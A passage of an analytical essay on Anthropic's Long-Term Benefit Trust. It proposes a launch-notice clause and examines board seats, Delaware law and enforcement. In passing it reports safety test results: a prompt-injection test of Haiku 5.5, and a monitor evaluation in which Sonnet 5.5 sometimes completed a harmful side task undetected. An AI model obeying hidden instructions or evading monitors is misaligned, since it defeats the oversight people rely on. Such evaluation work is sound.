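Long windows also overlap, so a drafter who wants one needs a selective trigger. With a name trigger and a 60-day window, the trustees would have had four open notices on September 10, for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.2 with its Mythos twin. The capability trigger would have reduced that to one or two.

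One solution is to split the notice. The company sends a short warning 60 days ahead, when it has a plan, and the full report 30 days ahead, when it has results, and the formal notice period begins only with the full report.

US merger review works similarly. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger notify the two federal antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days before closing. If an agency wants to investigate further, it demands more documents, and the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply them. The agencies' full-time lawyers and economists thus use the first 30 days for screening and expect to need much longer for a difficult case. That suggests 30 days is not generous for a handful of part-time trustees.

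Trustees would also benefit from being able to pause the notice period when a notice is incomplete. Without a limit, this power would come close to a veto, because they could always ask another question. Limiting them to one extension of two weeks would avoid that.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage of the essay, adds that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses newly trained models to create future ones. Both waits concern internal use. The worry is that models will improve their successors without human involvement, and a model might already have done much of that work by the time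 it reached customers.

For a trust, this is a good argument for giving internal use its own trigger, but it doesn't show that every public launch needs 60 to 90 days' notice. If the trustees examined a model two months earlier, before the company began using it internally, its release to customers might need only a short update.

### The cost of waiting, and emergencies

A delay of a few weeks can matter commercially. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three big American labs within ten days. If a late notice had pushed Fable 5.2 back by two weeks, to November 23, it would have come out after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon instead of before them. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Chinese rivals are six to twelve months behind,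 while only a few months often separate the leading American developers.

Anthropic has voluntarily accepted delays of this size. It moved the early training of its next model from November to January to gain six weeks for safety work, and Amodei acknowledged that such delays are costly. But the company can't cancel a required wait when a rival moves first.

A 30-day notice period need not delay a launch by 30 days. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before anyone outside the company got access. If it had sent notice on day 12, the 30 days would have ended on the launch date. The requirement is a burden mainly when the company changes its plans late, or has to tell the trustees about a model before deciding whether to release it.

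Delay can also be bad for safety. Haiku 5.5 is much harder to hijack than Haiku 4.5, the model it replaced. On one test, attackers who hid instructions in the material the model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. Each week of delay before such a release leaves customers with the more vulnerable model. For the same reason, a clause shouldn't restart the notice period whenever the company changes the model, or engineers who find a flaw three days before launch will have a reason not to fix it. Changes that only strengthen the safeguards should not affect the launch date.

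Most clauses of this sort need an emergency exception, which is the obvious loophole for a company that wants to avoid the notice requirement. A company might have good reason to rush if only the new version fixed a serious security hole in a model already in use, or if defenders needed a model to find flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The clause should explicitly exclude a competitor's launch, which may feel like an emergency but isn't one in this sense.

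SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A notice clause could also give the company 24 hours to explain itself after an emergency launch, and it should limit the launch to the people who need the model. The company must always be free to withdraw a model at once, as in the June suspension, without waiting for the trustees.

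A company could also try to satisfy the clause in advance. It might send a notice every January covering "any models we may release this year", or notify the trustees about dozens of possible launches and cancel most of them. An expiry date on each notice prevents the first tactic. The second is harder to prohibit, but trustees who receive five notices for every actual launch will at least recognize it.

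### What the notice should contain

SB 53 already requires a large developer to summarize in its public report its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The company could send the trustees the same report earlier and without redactions. The law allows redactions in the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the developer must explain them as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years. Giving the trustees that original would take the company almost no extra work, and it should explain any remaining gaps in the same way.

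A summary of test results can omit important findings even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic's public summary for Sonnet 5.5 is a good example to follow because it includes unfavorable comparisons. When an automated monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 completed a harmful side task undetected less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5. A company could have published only the first comparison. The clause should therefore require the company to compare the new model with both its predecessor and the strongest model, and to report every result that got worse.

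Trustees also need to know which tests the company skipped. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's abilities in chemical and biological weapons, without the experts and human participants it uses for frontier models. That may well be reasonable for a small model, but trustees can't judge the decision unless they know about it.

The notice should say which safeguards the company chose and why. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards as Opus 5 rather than the broader ones it uses for Opus 5.5, which also restrict some biology research. Its reason was that Sonnet 5.5 is much weaker at the work needed to develop new weapons. If the notice includes that reason, the trustees can ask how confident the company is in the difference in ability.

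Internal dissent is probably the most valuable item and the easiest to lose. Managers can summarize a serious objection as "some discussion of residual risk", so it is better to attach the objection in the employee's own words, without the name if the employee prefers. But if employees know the trustees will read what they write, some will stop writing things down, and a manager may encourage them to raise concerns only in meetings. The certifying officer can partly counter this by asking each lead tester directly whether they disagree with the launch and recording the answers.

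That officer should be a named person. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and such a rule mainly gives the signer a personal reason to ask questions first. The head of the product is a poor choice, because that person usually wants the launch most. The certificate should cover completeness as well as accuracy, since an officer could otherwise truthfully sign a list of correct results that leaves out the worst one.

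Whether the company must answer an objection in writing is harder to decide. Requiring a written answer turns the notice right into something like a consultation right. The company might also have to hand over the answer in a lawsuit, so its lawyers will want to make it bland. The duty still seems worth having, provided that the answer has to address each point and reach the directors before the launch. The directors could learn something even from a vague reply to a precise question, because they would see both.

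### Sharing launch plans once the company is listed

Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, and since then people could make money from knowing its launch plans. US law prohibits trading on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential, and an insider can also be liable for passing it to someone who trades. A flagship model's launch date could easily be important enough to count.

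Under a separate rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a listed company that gives important information to people such as analysts, fund managers or stockholders who are likely to trade on it must also give it to the public. The trustees hold stock on the Trust's behalf but have no equity of their own, so they probably aren't the kind of stockholder the rule covers. The drafter doesn't need to rely on that argument, because Regulation FD doesn't apply to disclosures to someone who has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. Each trustee should sign such an agreement before the first notice arrives, and so should any expert the trustees consult.

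This also means Regulation FD is a weak excuse for withholding a launch date from the trustees. Banks and lawyers routinely learn about mergers in advance under similar agreements.

The agreement should cover more than Anthropic's own stock. News of a strong coding model might move a software company's shares, and a trustee may advise a fund that owns those shares. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission won a jury verdict against Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive who had learned that his employer was about to be sold and bought options in a similar company. So trustees should get their trades approved in advance while a notice is open, and a trustee who also has an investment role may have to step back from one of the two jobs.

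The duties also have to outlast the appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms, as Morley and colleagues explain, and a departing trustee may know about launches several months away. However, the agreement can't stop anyone from reporting a possible violation to the SEC, and a careful drafter would extend that exception to safety regulators.

Ordinary precautions can help prevent leaks. The company can use a code name, keep a list of everyone who has seen the notice, and provide the test results on a system that records access. The system should still let trustees take notes and discuss the results with one another.

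### A specimen clause

The illustrative clause below is not Anthropic's wording, and a lawyer would have to fit it to the rest of the charter. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

> **1. Waiting period.** The Company shall not Launch a Covered Model until 30 days after every trustee has received a complete notice. The trustees may extend this period once, by up to 14 days, by identifying in writing something the notice omits.

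*Note.* "Shall not Launch" makes this a true waiting period, which "shall give 30 days' notice" might not.

> **2. Covered Model.** A model is a Covered Model if (a) its score on the tests in Schedule A is higher than, or within two points of, the best score of any model the Company has Launched, or (b) the Company has not ruled out that the model crosses a risk threshold that no Launched model has crossed. A model already in use becomes a Covered Model if the Company proposes to materially weaken its safeguards or to restore access that was suspended for safety reasons. A model's name does not affect whether it is a Covered Model. The Company may change Schedule A only with the trustees' agreement.

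*Note.* The two-point margin would cover models like Sonnet 5.5, so this version would require more notices than a strict record test. A company might reasonably bargain for a smaller margin. The clause's last sentence contains a veto, but only over the choice of tests.

> **3. Launch.** The Company Launches a model each time it first (a) uses the model for substantial work on training another model, (b) gives access to anyone outside the Company, except people who only test the model and report their results, (c) makes the model generally available, or (d) publishes its weights. A change described in the second sentence of paragraph 2 is also a Launch. If the trustees have already received a complete notice about the model, the waiting period for steps (b) and (c) is 10 days.

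Anthropic would have had to give notice of Mythos Preview before the April preview, even though the model never went on general sale. If Anthropic's internal use from February 24 included substantial work on training another model, the notice would have been due by January 25, and the preview would have needed only an update. The shorter notice period for updates gives the company a reason to send its first notice early.

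> **4. Contents.** The notice shall state the planned date and extent of access, all safety test results, any planned tests the Company did not run, the known risks, the safeguards and the reasons for choosing them. It shall attach any written disagreement from employees who tested the model. A named officer who does not manage the product shall ask the lead testers whether they disagree with the Launch, record their answers in the notice and certify that the notice is accurate and complete.

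> **5. Answers.** If a trustee objects in writing at least three business days before the Launch, the certifying officer shall answer each point in writing before the Launch and send the objection and the answer to every director.

The three days protect the company from an objection on the final evening. The directors receive both documents because they, unlike the trustees, can vote to change the plan.

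> **6. Emergencies.** The Company may Launch without waiting if delay would create an imminent risk of death, serious injury or major damage to computer systems. It shall limit access to what the emergency requires, give the trustees its reasons within 24 hours and send a complete notice within five days. A competitor's actions are not an emergency. The Company may restrict or withdraw any model at any time.

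> **7. Changes and expiry.** A notice expires 60 days after the waiting period ends. The waiting period restarts if the model's capabilities increase materially, but not if the Company only strengthens its safeguards.

The company could try to present a stronger model as a safety update. The tests in Schedule A should show whether the model's score went up.

> **8. Confidentiality.** Until the information is public, each trustee shall keep the notice confidential and shall not trade in the Company's securities, or in any other company's securities whose price the information could affect. These duties continue after the trustee leaves office. They do not prevent a trustee from reporting to a regulator or from discussing the notice with an adviser who has accepted the same duties.

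*Note.* The adviser exception matters because the trustees may include no specialist in, say, biological weapons. If the company could refuse to let their expert sign, the trustees could receive a complete notice that none of them was able to assess.

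## What a trust can do once it has been told

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a launch themselves. They can try to persuade the executives and directors who can, or use the Class T stock to replace some of those directors.

### Questions and private advice

A trustee's easiest response to a notice is to ask questions about it. The information agreement obliges the company to answer, with some exceptions, and a good question can delay a launch before anyone formally objects. Suppose a trustee asks how the new model's filter held up when people attacked it for a week, and the company has only tested it for an afternoon. An executive who already had doubts about the launch would then have a specific reason to wait.

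The trustees have to know enough to ask such a question. In mid-2026, when the Trust had only three members, Kingston, a business ethics professor, thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of an AI system. Christopher Stubbs has since joined. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. This is useful because a safety test that a model passed once may not mean much, and a trustee should ask how many times the company ran it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written after Stubbs was appointed, still described the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can partly make up for this by asking the company to pay for an outside expert.

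The trustees can also advise the company privately. This is probably the most effective step in ordinary cases, because executives can change a plan without admitting that anyone made them do it. But private advice is easy to ignore, and trustees who comment on everything will struggle to show when an objection is serious. They should agree in advance on a distinct form for serious objections, such as a letter that a majority of them sign.

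### Going to the board

The board can order management to wait. Trustees who want a delay can write to every director, or start with one who is likely to take up the matter. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, a role that usually includes chairing discussions held without management.

They could also go to the safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has spent much of his career on products that cannot be sold until a regulator approves them. When Anthropic announced his appointment in April 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines.

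The committee's two members can arrange a call within the hour, so it is the quickest part of the board to reach. But it has only the powers the board has given it, and *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Reuters story on the filing, names its members but doesn't describe those powers. If the committee can only review and recommend, it has to persuade the full board before anything changes. The board could vote, by its ordinary procedure, to let the committee delay a launch for, say, ten days, which would make a short notice period much more useful.

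### Public objection and resignation

A trustee who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't publish test results or the date of an unannounced launch. The trustee could announce a disagreement with the company over safety without giving details. That would get attention quickly at a listed company worth more than a trillion dollars, but even a vague statement might reveal more than the agreement allows.

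Resigning would attract similar attention, but a trustee can do it only once. It also removes the vote of whoever was most worried, and the remaining trustees may take a while to choose a successor. The seat Cuéllar left in August was still empty in late October. A threat to resign is probably more useful than resigning, because the company can still act to prevent the resignation.

A Class T director's resignation leaves more of a public record than a trustee's. A listed company generally has four business days to report a director's departure to the SEC, and if the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company has to describe the disagreement. The rule doesn't cover the trustees of a stockholder. The report could still come too late to affect the launch. If a director resigned on the Thursday before a Saturday launch, the company could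 wait until the following Wednesday to file.

### Who fills the seven seats

If persuasion fails, the trustees can remove directors and elect new ones. How much this achieves depends on how many of the seven board seats they control.

Before the stock market listing, the Trust had the right to fill four seats and the stockholders filled three. When Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. That majority ended 38 days later, on May 22, when Jay Kreps left the board. By Kingston's count, his departure left three directors from each side.

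It isn't certain who the fourth Trust director was. Kingston first assumed it was Liddell, but later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. If so, the trustees' majority included the company's president, who would have had little reason to vote against a launch her management team supported. The trustees could still have secured four votes if they were determined to, because they could replace any director in their four seats.

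The listing changed the terms of the Trust's fourth board seat. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which draws on the filing, the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

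| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the Trust fills alone | 4 | 3 |
| Seats the stockholders fill | 3 | 3 |
| Seats that need both the Trust and the committee | 0 | 1 |

All four directors on the Trust's side count as Class T directors, which gives that class a majority of the seats, but the trustees can freely choose only three of them. The Irish Times reports that Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the analysis of the pre-listing Charter, said the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority but had not fundamentally changed the company's governance. That seems right for most business, but in a close vote over a launch, the fourth director could decide the outcome.

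Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. According to Reuters, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. Boards usually choose their committees by majority vote. If Anthropic's board does, the seventh director could join the Trust's three directors to change the committee's membership. The trustees should find out whether the Charter or bylaws prevent that.

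The founder share gives the founders control of the three stockholder seats. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that this share keeps 50.1% of the vote even if the company issues more Class A shares. The founders' candidate would therefore win even if every other stockholder voted for someone else.

A majority of the seven founders normally directs the share, so four people can choose three directors. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, as long as enough Class A stockholders take part. A deadlock among the founders could therefore give the choice to ordinary investors, who may be even less willing to accept a delayed launch.

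This arrangement can end if founders leave and fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes back the founder share without paying for it. The Trust keeps its seats, and the Class A stockholders elect the other directors.

The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which could weaken the Trust by making directors harder to remove. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a member of a staggered board only for cause, which means serious misconduct or something close to it. Disagreement over a launch would not qualify. A charter can override the default, and anyone drafting a similar structure should include that override.

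The seventh director may be the most independent person on the board, since neither the trustees nor the founders can remove that director on their own. But the seat may be empty. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that one of the seven seats was vacant, and in early November Financial Express still named only six directors. The trustees can fill the vacancy as soon as they have a candidate if it is one of the Trust's own three seats, but they need the committee if it is the seventh.

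### Why directors need not obey the trustees

A director whom the trustees have just elected does not work for them. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987) that directors owe loyalty to the corporation and all its stockholders, with no special duty to the class of stock that elected them. If directors took orders from whoever chose them, nobody on the board would be responsible for the company as a whole.

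All seven directors also have the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's board. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites the Delaware provision, section 365, to argue that the law already gave directors discretion before the Trust existed. This is correct, but the same discretion lets directors disagree with the trustees. One Class T director may vote to delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon, while another may vote to release it because customers need it and the risk looks small.

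Under Section 365, a director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Two directors could therefore read the same test results, vote in opposite ways and both be safe from liability. The trustees' objection still matters, because a director who refused to read it would have trouble claiming to be informed.

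Directors who favor a delay have some further protection. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this reduced the value of their shares in the near term. Investors who bought stock after that warning would find it hard to complain that they weren't told.

The trustees can ask about a candidate's general views and choose someone whose record makes the vote fairly easy to predict, much as American presidents do with judges. They can't rely on a promised vote, because a director who promised to delay a launch before seeing the evidence would not be exercising judgment, and someone could later use the promise to attack the decision.

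The trustees also have some influence over the directors they have already elected. Every director has the same duties, but a Class T director who wants to stay on the board has a reason to listen to the trustees. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trustees can't determine these directors' everyday decisions. If the trustees disagree with them, they have to undertake the work of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

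### A five-day example

Suppose Anthropic's management can launch models without the board's approval, and it notifies the trustees on Monday that it will launch one on Saturday. The trustees read the summary, speak to the safety team on Tuesday and object on Wednesday, asking for two more weeks of testing. The chief executive refuses that evening. To stop the launch, the board has to pass a resolution by Friday night.

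A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Here the chief executive sits on the board and won't sign, so the directors need a special meeting. The company's bylaws determine who can call one and how much notice it requires. Many companies require 24 or 48 hours. With a 48-hour rule, a director who called the meeting on Wednesday evening could hold it on Friday evening, a few hours before the launch date. If the trustees had waited until Thursday evening to object, the earliest possible meeting would have been on Saturday evening.

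The bylaws could also prevent the Trust's three directors from calling the meeting on their own, if only the chair, the chief executive or a majority of directors can call one. A board also needs a quorum, usually a majority of all its seats, including empty ones, so at least four directors would have to attend. If the seventh seat were vacant, the three stockholder-elected directors could block a vote by staying away, though they might breach their duties by doing so.

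Suppose the meeting does take place and the three stockholder-elected directors support management. They don't have to, but the trustees can't count on them to do otherwise.

| The Trust's three directors | Seventh director | Votes for and against delay | What happens on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for delay | For delay | 4–3 | The launch waits |
| All for delay | Against delay | 3–4 | The launch goes ahead |
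| All for delay | Absent or seat empty | 3–3 | The launch goes ahead |
| Two for delay, one against | For delay | 3–4 | The launch goes ahead |

If one of the Trust's own directors opposes the delay, the trustees could try to replace that director on Thursday. Delaware law normally allows stockholders to act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, if holders of enough votes sign. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could remove the director and elect a successor by signing a single document. But a charter can prohibit written consents, and the charters of listed companies often do. If the Trust's company had such a prohibition, its Charter would need an exception for Class T stock.

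The trustees would also have to agree among themselves. With four in office, they could split two against two, and the Trust Agreement would need a way to break the tie.

The trustees would then need a candidate who had already passed the company's conflict checks and was willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies on a day's notice, in the middle of a dispute. They are unlikely to find one on Thursday, so trustees should keep one or two candidates ready. The new director would have about a day to read the evidence before voting. If the new director and the seventh director both favored delay, the vote would change from 3–4 to 4–3.

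If the seventh director supports the launch, the trustees can replace all three of their own directors and still lose the vote to delay it 3–4. Before the listing, they could have replaced any of their four directors who opposed the delay, and won 4–3 if the new directors agreed with them. Timing and finding candidates would have been just as hard, but the trustees would not have needed anyone else's consent.

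A tie favors management only because the launch doesn't need the board's approval. A tie would block a decision that does need it, such as issuing a large block of new stock. When no launch is pending, the board could adopt a standing rule that it must approve every frontier model before release. Then the Trust's three directors could hold up a launch whenever the seventh seat was empty or its occupant abstained. Four directors would have to vote for such a rule, and four could later repeal it.

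Replacing the chief executive would not be easier. The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out. A majority of the board could, as OpenAI's board did with its chief executive for a few days in 2023, but that again requires the vote of the seventh director or a director elected by the stockholders.

### What the safety policy adds

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees a role even when there is no dispute. By mid-2026, they could reportedly request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models, and approve the reviewers. They were also reportedly entitled to regular safety briefings.

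A review would take far longer than five days, so one that begins when the trustees are told of a launch can't help them with that launch, but an earlier review could help them prepare. If reviewers found in September that the company's tests underestimated a model's hacking ability, the trustees would know to ask about those tests when the next model's notice arrived in November.

The trustees' power to approve the reviewers is a real veto, though a narrow one. A company that picks its own reviewers can choose people who are friendly to it or who lack the expertise to find much. The trustees can reject those people and wait for better names. That power doesn't extend to approving the model, and neither the requests nor the briefings would stop Saturday's launch.

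Since its first version in 2023, the policy has also provided for the board to consult the Trust before approving changes to it. Suppose the policy required another week of testing before Saturday's launch. Management proposes on Tuesday to drop the requirement, the trustees object on Wednesday, and the board considers their objection on Friday. If the seventh director sides with the three directors whom the stockholders elected, the change passes 4–3 and the launch goes ahead on schedule. California law would require Anthropic to publish and explain a material change to its safety framework, but would allow 30 days to do so.

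Anthropic could not remove a charter right quickly. The board would have to propose an amendment and the stockholders would have to approve it. A listed company also has to send its stockholders formal documents before such a change can take effect, which takes weeks. To change the Trust's own rights, the company would also need either the trustees' consent or enough votes for the supermajority override. The trustees would have time to object publicly, seek legal advice or replace directors while their rights were still in force.

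A safety policy needs to be easier to change than a charter because the tests and the threats change every few months, but the trustees' access to the test results does not need to change with them. The trustees could ask Anthropic to put the briefings and the right to request a review into the information agreement, and leave the details of the tests in the policy.

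## Enforcing the right and keeping it in force

Anthropic could breach the Trust's notice right by acting without telling the trustees, or it could lawfully remove the right by amendment. A court can help with a breach, at least if the trustees hear of it in time. How well the right is protected against amendment depends on who has to agree to the change.

### Going to court before the action

Trustees who learned that the company was about to act without the required notice would go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which decides company disputes without a jury and can hear an urgent case within days. They would ask for an injunction ordering the company to wait until it had given notice. To get a preliminary injunction, they would have to show that they would probably win the case, that they faced harm money could not repair, and that this harm outweighed the harm a delay would do to the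 company.

The Trust can show irreparable harm more easily than most plaintiffs because it has no financial stake, so a payment could not make up for the lost chance to act. The clause can also include the company's agreement that a missed notice causes irreparable harm, since Delaware judges usually accept such statements. The harm from delay is harder to argue about. If the company had promised customers a launch date, a judge would be more willing to delay the launch for five days than for two months.

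*Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012) is an encouraging precedent. Two producers of construction materials had exchanged confidential information while discussing a friendly merger. Martin Marietta later made a hostile bid and disclosed some of Vulcan's information without first following the notice procedure in their agreement. The court barred it for four months from pursuing the bid, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order. For a breach of the Trust's clause, however, a court would more likely make the company wait only the five days' notice it owed.

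### Undoing a merger and undoing a launch

If the trustees find out too late, they can ask for a declaration that the company broke the rule, for damages, or for a ruling that the action was invalid. A declaration is most useful when the two sides disagree in good faith about the clause, such as whether heavy internal use counts as a launch, because it settles the question for next time. Damages are nearly worthless, since the Trust would have lost no money.

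An attack on validity works best against a merger. The board has to approve the agreement, the stockholders usually have to vote, and the company has to file a certificate with the state. A serious mistake in any of these steps can put the deal's validity in doubt. A stockholder challenged Microsoft's 2023 purchase of Activision Blizzard for about $69 billion, arguing that Activision's board had approved an incomplete draft and sent stockholders a defective notice. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed in 2024, months after the deal closed.

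Delaware's legislature changed the law that summer to make such mistakes less dangerous, and a court can also validate a defective act later. Judges are also reluctant to separate two companies that have already merged. The threat of invalidity has most of its effect before closing, when the buyer's lawyers insist on proof that everyone entitled to notice received it.

A model launch needs no stockholder vote and no filing to make it legally effective, and customers don't check the Charter before they subscribe. To reverse a launch, a judge would have to order the company to switch off a working product. Delaware courts generally order this kind of positive step only after a trial or on undisputed facts. Even then, the order would not undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model's help, or retrieve published weights.

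The Charter may protect the Trust better when Anthropic transfers a model than when it launches one. loops found that the September 2026 version required advance notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, and before a transfer of most of the shares. A launch is probably not a transfer, because customers who use Claude over the internet receive its answers and never hold the model itself. Selling the weights to another company would much more clearly count as a transfer. Since a buyer could copy the weights within hours, the trustees would need their injunction before the sale went through.

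The clause should specify the remedy for a launch without notice. It could require the company to suspend access until it has given notice and the waiting period has ended. With a 30-day period, a company that launched on November 9 and gave notice on November 11 would have to keep the model offline until December 11. The clause needs an exception for customers who would be in danger without the model, such as a hospital that already depends on it.

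### Who can sue, and how the trustees would find out

The Trust is the natural plaintiff because Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract between a company and its stockholders, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. But the trustees would need money for lawyers and might have to ask the company they were suing for it. The clause should require the company to pay their reasonable legal costs.

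It would be odd for the trust to sue, since it elects most of the board. The trustees would need a court mainly when they could not get the board to order management to comply, or when there was no time for the board to meet.

Other people can enforce the Trust Agreement, but they would be suing over how the trustees ran the Trust, perhaps because the trustees had ignored a notice. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so the agreement has to name others who can. The agreement was still private when loops wrote in early October 2026, and Anthropic made it public on October 26 with its stock market filing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founder share can each enforce it. Outside stockholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power continuously for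 a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. That percentage excludes the founder share and any shares the trustees own.

At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, a 10% stake would cost roughly $100 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much of the stock is nonvoting, so few outside investors could acquire one. The founders could probably reach 10% by pooling their ordinary shares. Their holdings, as listed by Financial Express, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, so the founders own about a tenth of all the stock and a larger part of the voting stock.

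No one can sue over a missed notice until someone discovers that it was missed. The trustees would learn of a public launch the day it happened. They would learn of a change in control of the listed company within days, because the buyer and the company have to file reports with the SEC. Internal use of a model or a private transfer could stay secret for months. The trustees' best source of information is probably board meetings, if they attend as often as Weinberg and Pau were told.

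As a stockholder, the Trust can also demand minutes and other board materials under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, if it has a proper purpose. It can sue if the company has not answered within five business days. This process is too slow to prevent a breach, but the Trust can use it to investigate one afterward. A drafter could require a named officer to certify every quarter that the company has given every notice it owed.

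### Charter, contract or policy

These remedies are available only if the right is legally binding, which depends on where the company has written it down.

| Where the right is | Who can change it | What the trustees can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and stockholders, normally with the Trust's consent | Seek an injunction and perhaps challenge the action's validity |
| Contract with the Trust | The company and the Trust, or whoever the amendment clause names | Seek an injunction, but the action usually remains valid |
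| Company policy | The board or management | Object, go public or use their power over board seats |

Anthropic's safety policy illustrates the trade-off. Sharma reports that the Trust must explicitly approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose. The board must approve it too. This approval right is much stronger on paper than a right to notice, but it is in the document Anthropic can change most easily. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework, but the state would bring that case, and the trustees could not make it do so.

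A contract seems a good compromise, but for a while it was unclear how far a Delaware company could limit its board by contract. The doubt came from a case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When the bank listed its stock in 2014, it agreed to get its founder's approval for 18 categories of decisions, which covered most of the important things its board might do. A pension fund that owned some of the stock sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the approval rights invalid because, under Delaware law, the board runs the company unless the charter provides otherwise. The bank could have put most of the same rights in its charter.

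Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the corporation law has allowed a company to sign a contract with its stockholders that restricts its actions or requires someone's consent to them. The contract can't contradict the charter, and the company must receive something in return that its board considers enough.

The new law did not apply to the Moelis case, which was already in court. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the earlier decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the agreement would have survived a prompt challenge. A drafter should therefore rely on the new law, which remains in force, rather than on the bank's victory.

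A plain notice right was never at much risk of being held invalid, since it leaves the decision with the board. The statute matters more for a waiting period, which stops the board from acting for a time. Anthropic's Trust can rely on the statute because it owns a share. An advisory council with no stock could not, so a company that wanted to give such a council a waiting period should issue it a share or put the right in the charter.

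The Supreme Court's decision is also a warning to trustees. If they let three launches pass without the promised notice, the company may argue that they have accepted the practice. They should object in writing to each missed notice, even when they have no objection to the launch itself.

### How the Trust could lose its rights

The trustees can agree to give up a right. Without their agreement, an ordinary charter amendment to remove it should fail, because Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would adversely change its special rights. The Trust holds all of Class T and would decide that vote alone.

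The supermajority override therefore needs some other legal basis. The drafters could have built it into the Class T stock from the beginning, so that the Trust never held an unconditional right. Or they could have put it in the Trust Agreement and allowed the stockholders to change the Trust itself. loops found no override in the September 2026 Charter and concluded that it must be in the agreement.

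In *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, Stein-Perlman reached a different conclusion about the 2024 version, finding that an amendment affecting the Trust needed approval by a defined supermajority of stockholders and by at least 75% of the board. Anthropic may have moved the override in the meantime, or the two writers may have read the same difficult articles differently.

Stockholders could initially meet the threshold in the older Charter with 75% of the voting power. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI and its risks, this figure rose to 85% one year after the last step in the Trust's growth. The other way to meet the threshold required, among other things, the votes of 75% of the founders' common stock. If the last step came in November 2024, as Stein-Perlman expected, the 85% figure applied from November 2025. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justified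 the increase by arguing that the company would need to adjust the design less as it gained experience, while the stakes would become higher.

The 75% board requirement may have protected the Trust even better. When the board had five members, four had to approve a change, so the Trust could block one once it had elected two directors willing to vote against it. On the present board of seven, the same rule would require six votes, so any two of the three directors whose seats the Trust fills alone could block a change. A drafter should check whether the rule is still in the restated Charter before relying on it.

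A merger can sometimes remove a right that the company could not remove by amendment. Usually, the company merges with a shell company it owns, and the merger agreement replaces the old stock with new stock that lacks the right. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that preferred stockholders could vote on such a deal because their protective provision covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, the provision lacked those words and the stockholders had no vote. Any provision that protects a trust should include that phrase. It should also cover subsidiaries, because the company could otherwise move its model development into one and avoid giving notice.

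### Could the founders and employees overrule the Trust?
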